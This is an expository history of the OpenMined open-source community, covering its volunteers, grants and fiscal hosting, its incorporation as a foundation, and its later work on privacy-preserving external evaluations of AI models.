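The first two figures are explicitly for Slack, as is the "over 7000" in TWIML's *Secure and Private Deep Learning with Pysyft*, an introduction to a video demonstration by Trask from about the same time as the research announcement.

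Trask's teaching and publicity seem to have brought in many of these people. Monteiro found the project through one of his tweets. Nick Duddy, a marketing consultant, told OpenMined (2019) that he heard Trask speak in Cambridge and, though he didn't fully understand the talk, joined Slack as roughly its 500th member. Grayson Carroll, a software engineer interviewed by OpenMined (2020), had gone to college with Trask, who got in touch when the project was starting.

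An online course probably did the most to bring in volunteers. In May 2019 Udacity announced a scholarship programme in private AI, funded by Facebook, that would teach students to use PySyft. The programme had 5,000 places (Etherington, *Udacity Lauches Secure and Private AI Scholarship*, 2019). Trask presented the course to developers in Facebook's *A Sneak Peek of Udacity's New Machine Learning Course* (2019). OpenMined's membership more than doubled between October 2018 and early 2020, and some contributors came through the course. But by then OpenMined counted over 12,000 students and about 7,000 members, so thousands of students had never joined.

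### Members and contributors

The case for letting everyone in is that nobody can tell in advance who will be useful. Karl Higley, a former Spotify engineer, joined OpenMined's Slack in late October 2019 hoping to train a film recommender on a few old phones. PySyft couldn't yet do what the recommender needed, so Higley started fixing it, found deeper problems and fixed those too. By January, as Higley told OpenMined (2020), he had "somehow ended up being its release manager", and a grant was paying for the work.

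Kritika took a slower route into the community, which she describes in *What it's like to join the OpenMined Community*. She took the Udacity course, joined a study group, and became a mentor to beginners. Google Summer of Code rejected her proposal for a differential privacy project, but OpenMined turned it into a research project, and she later led the research team in that field. Openness also brought in people whom a programming test would have excluded, such as Duddy, who helped local organisers run meetups and had never contributed code.

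All of these stories come from OpenMined's own blog, though, where people who joined and soon left were unlikely to appear. Nabanita Dash is a partial exception, having told OpenMined (2021) about finding the community through Trask's course and joining before being ready to commit.

Joining Slack takes a minute and carries no obligation. In a16z's *Learning from Open Source Communities*, the open-source researcher Nadia Eghbal objects to the word "members" because it hides the difference between a project's contributors and its users. Yin's 58 contributors equalled 4.6% of the Slack membership in October 2017. By early 2020 OpenMined had more than 250 contributors, equal to about 3.6% of its membership.

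Even these percentages are rough comparisons. Someone could fix a bug on GitHub without joining Slack, and Duddy's work would not appear in the contributor count. Both totals are also cumulative, so a person who signed up in 2017 and lost interest within a week could still be counted as a member in 2020, and someone who fixed one typo was still counted as a contributor.

A low ratio is normal for open-source software. NumPy (2020), the project behind a widely used Python library for numerical work, found that 9% of the people who answered its user survey had contributed, and that only a fifth of those did so regularly. Regular contributors were therefore under 2% of respondents, who were probably keener than the average user. So OpenMined's ratio is not a sign of failure, but its membership figures measure its audience much better than its workforce.

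In the portfolio *Engineering Leadership at OpenMined*, Markovic (2025), a former leader, recalls running an engineering team of more than 80 people at an unspecified date, in a community that grew to over 14,000. This is the closest thing to a count of active members. The team would be about 0.6% of the membership, but that leaves out the volunteers who taught, wrote and ran events.

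## From unincorporated project to nonprofit foundation

In 2017, OpenMined described itself as "unincorporated". An unincorporated project generally has little legal existence apart from its members. It has trouble opening a bank account, signing a contract or employing anyone, so somebody has to do these things personally and take on the risk. Many American foundations also give only to registered charities.

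A fiscal host solves these problems. It is an existing legal organisation that receives a project's money and pays its bills, usually keeping a percentage. OpenMined raised money on Open Collective, a website that lets groups do this "without having to create a legal entity" and publishes their accounts. One host on the site, a US charity called Open Collective Foundation, charged 5% on card and PayPal donations and 8% on wire transfers and cheques, according to the Fiscal Sponsor Directory.

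### Small donations and the first paid work

OpenMined's Open Collective page lists individual donors from June 2018 onwards. People could give $5 a month as backers or $100 a month as sponsors, and Trask gave $10. The ten largest individual donors gave just under $6,000 between them, while the ten largest organisational donors gave $3.8 million, over 98% of everything the account received.

OpenMined began paying contributors well before it became a legal entity. OpenMined's *RAAIS Grant Announcement*, probably from summer 2019, offered three grants of £2,000 a month for three months, or half that rate for six. The money came from the RAAIS Foundation, a British charity for AI education and research. Outside institutions proposed the projects. A United Nations privacy group wanted a translation service that could not read the text it translated. The same group and Oxford University wanted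 a platform for federated learning. A researcher at the Broad Institute, a genetics centre in Massachusetts, wanted a tool to train a model on several organisations' encrypted data. Grant holders, unlike the volunteers, had a deadline and someone expecting the result.

On 6 December 2019 the PyTorch team announced a much larger gift of $250,000, again through the RAAIS Foundation. Some of it paid fellows to connect PySyft to CrypTen, PyTorch's own tool for secure multi-party computation. Other fellows worked on federated learning for phones and web browsers, and OpenMined offered £2,000 a month for this part-time work, twice the earlier half-time rate. OpenMined also planned competitions with cash prizes for running a demonstration fastest, or for being first to break the software's protections and reach hidden data.

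The nine fellows included Karl Higley, PySyft's release manager. OpenMined said when it announced them that it was "strongly biased" towards people who were already involved. This was an easy and reliable way to choose programmers, since OpenMined had already seen their work, but it also favoured people who could afford to work unpaid first.

The next large gift, $300,000, came from the operator of BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Block's *BitMEX operator is donating $2.5M to coronavirus relief efforts* (20 April 2020) reported it as one of four grants of between $300,000 and $1 million. OpenMined was helping developers of COVID-19 apps protect users' privacy, for example so that an app could warn people they were breaking quarantine without giving their location to a central authority. According to BitMEX's *How We Are Responding to COVID-19*, the grant would let OpenMined's developers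 and teachers move to full-time and part-time hours.

In early 2020 OpenMined also advertised for research scientists, research engineers and a core programming team. Its main aim for the year was "to put software into production", which meant moving from demonstrations to software that organisations could rely on. This was ambitious, since its library still carried a warning in May 2020 not to protect data with it. In 2021 the Sloan Foundation gave OpenMined $648,000 for two years of core operating costs, whereas earlier grants had mostly paid for particular pieces of work.

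### Which organisation held the money

It is unclear who held the first small donations. Open Collective Foundation began hosting projects in 2018, but its total revenue that year was only $2,332, according to ProPublica's *Opencollective Foundation*, a collection of its tax returns. OpenMined may have had a different host at first.

Open Collective Foundation was probably the host by 2020, since that year's return lists Trask as its unpaid treasurer. It was certainly the host in 2021, because Sloan made its grant to Open Collective Foundation on OpenMined's behalf. The host's income from services also exactly matches payments in OpenMined's accounts, with $332,000 from Meta Platforms Technologies in 2021 and $498,960 from Twitter in 2022. These payments may therefore have been fees for work rather than gifts.

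Trask remained treasurer until 8 December 2022, so for about two years he led a project while helping to govern the organization that hosted it. A host can benefit from having a project leader on its board, but treasurer is an awkward post for someone whose own project has money in its accounts.

The largest grant of this period came from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which in September 2023 recommended $6 million for software that would give outside researchers and auditors access to advanced AI systems. It had recommended $28,320 in April 2022 for research on privacy technology and AI safety. Grantable's *Opencollective Foundation*, a list of the host's funders, records $6,000,200 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2023. That foundation manages charitable funds for other donors, and the amount and year suggest that it was passing on Open Philanthropy's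 grant to OpenMined through the host.

| Date | Donor | Amount | Who handled the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 2019 | RAAIS Foundation | £18,000 | RAAIS Foundation |
| December 2019 | PyTorch team | $250,000 | RAAIS Foundation |
| From April 2020 | BitMEX | $300,000 | Probably Open Collective Foundation |
| 2021 | Sloan Foundation | $648,000 | Open Collective Foundation |
| From June 2021 | Meta Platforms Technologies | $332,000 | Open Collective Foundation |
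| From February 2022 | Twitter | $498,960 | Open Collective Foundation |
| From December 2022 | Microsoft | $500,000 | Open Collective Foundation |
| From July 2023 | Georgetown University | $549,600 | Open Collective Foundation |
| September 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $6,000,000 | Probably Open Collective Foundation |
| 2024 or later | Open Philanthropy | $10,943,400 | OpenMined Foundation |

### The host closes

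In February 2024, Open Collective Foundation announced that it would dissolve by the end of the year. Sustain, an open-source group, attributes the closure to financial difficulties. Acuay and Westdijk (2024) reported in *An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors* that the foundation had stopped hosting projects on 30 September. By then, many projects had set up their own charities or found new hosts, and many others had closed.

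Open Source Collective, a sister organisation of Open Collective Foundation, was an obvious new home for a software project, but its tax status had serious drawbacks for one that depended on foundation grants. Under US tax law it is a 501(c)(6), the category for business associations, while Open Collective Foundation was a 501(c)(3), or charity. Open Source Collective warned the stranded projects in a letter that some donors could fund only charities, and that moving money from one type of host to the other might be difficult.

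OpenMined became a charity itself. The OpenMined Foundation's first Form 990, the yearly return that nonprofits file, lists 2024 as the year of formation and Delaware as the legal home. The form is on Siviq, a website that republishes US tax data.

The timing makes the host's closure the most likely reason OpenMined incorporated, though only OpenMined can confirm this. The return gives no month, so the foundation may already have existed when the host announced that it was closing. OpenMined's *Building the public network for non-public information* mentions its charitable status without giving a reason for it. OpenMined also had a financial motive. At the host's standard 8%, the $6 million grant would have cost $480,000 in fees. In *The (Legal) Future of Privacy Guides*, a discussion at another volunteer project, an adviser put the cost of starting a charity at several thousand dollars plus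 continuing paperwork, in return for nearly full autonomy.

OpenMined's Open Collective page also records a "Final Disbursement" of $3,132,763.90, which almost certainly went to the OpenMined Foundation from an account the host kept for the $6 million grant. The entry gives the opposite direction, "from OpenMined Foundation to Silicon Valley Community Foundation - OpenMined Grant #2", which would make sense if the foundation had billed the account. However, the entry is a deduction in a category for "divested" funds, and the host's 2024 return, also on Siviq, includes $11.8 million of "fund disbursement". The name "OpenMined Grant #2" also fits, because the $6 million was Open Philanthropy's second grant to OpenMined.

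### The foundation's first year

The OpenMined Foundation reported revenue of $6.10 million and expenses of $2.39 million for 2024, leaving a surplus of $3.71 million. If the final disbursement counted as revenue, about half the income was money that OpenMined had already raised, which would make the surplus less remarkable for a new organisation. All but $7,449 of the revenue came from contributions, and none came from selling software or services.

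Contractors received $2.04 million, or 86% of all spending, and the foundation had only one employee. Most of the senior managers seem to have been contractors too, since the pay of the chief product officer ($192,460), the head of engineering ($143,333) and the chief financial officer ($133,333) matches payments in the list of the highest-paid contractors. Another 22 people worked outside the United States, nine of them in Europe and the rest across six other regions. OpenMined had therefore remained international and remote, as it had been as a volunteer project, but it now paid a core group to do the work.

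Trask worked 40 hours a week as president and executive director without pay. The board had three voting members, and the return counts two of them as independent, which on this form depends mainly on pay and business dealings. Those two must be Trask and the secretary, the only unpaid people among the listed officers and directors. The count is accurate for tax purposes, but it includes Trask himself, so it does not mean that two outsiders were supervising him.

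The thousands of people on OpenMined's Slack were not legal members either. According to the return, the foundation has no members, and nobody outside the board elects directors or has to approve the board's decisions. An informal project does not guarantee volunteers a vote, and OpenMined's volunteers had always depended heavily on Trask. But the foundation could have given them a vote when it incorporated, and it did not.

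The return reports 28 volunteers, compared with a community of over 14,000. It also reports $470,194 of services and facilities from unnamed donors, about a sixth of the foundation's costs when these donations are counted among them. The move towards paid work had begun about five years earlier with the RAAIS grants, so incorporation did not cause it.

Incorporating let OpenMined sign its own contracts, keep a reserve and receive grants directly, without depending on a host that might close. It had not needed to incorporate to raise money, since it had already received roughly $10 million through other organisations. The next grant was its largest yet. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds Open Philanthropy's recommendations, lists $10,943,400 over two years for the OpenMined Foundation to work on testing advanced AI models.

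### From personal data to AI evaluations

In 2017 OpenMined's stated purpose was "to provide federated machine learning using blockchain technology", with individuals selling access to their own data. It now describes its mission as building "the public network for non-public information". OpenMined still aims to let people learn from data without copying it, but it has dropped the blockchain, and the data is now more likely to belong to a hospital, a research laboratory or a technology company than to an individual. In its 2024 return, the foundation predicts that PySyft will lead to 1,000 times more data in every scientific field. That is a long way off, since OpenMined's own list of pilots and partnerships names eight organisations.

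The early concern with controlling AI has also returned as a more practical effort to let outsiders examine AI systems. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials. In one, researchers used PySyft to study the video site Dailymotion without seeing its data, and found that its recommendations did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. In the other, the UK's AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic tested a model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can prove which program it ran.

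Beers and Toner argue that companies can no longer use privacy, security or trade secrets as conclusive excuses for refusing access. The second trial supports this only weakly, because it used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions, so neither side had secrets to protect. Beers and Toner also acknowledge that companies could still reject any question, and suggest that laws may have to compel them to cooperate. Both work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined has thanked for early funding, so their assessment is not disinterested.

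A trial in August 2026 answered the objection about public material, because both sides had real secrets to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluation group AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that this stops a company from training a model on the test questions. Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, so "frontier-class" is generous. The trial relied on secure hardware enclaves rather than the homomorphic encryption of Trask's first post. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the hardware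 to keep Google out of computers it operated.
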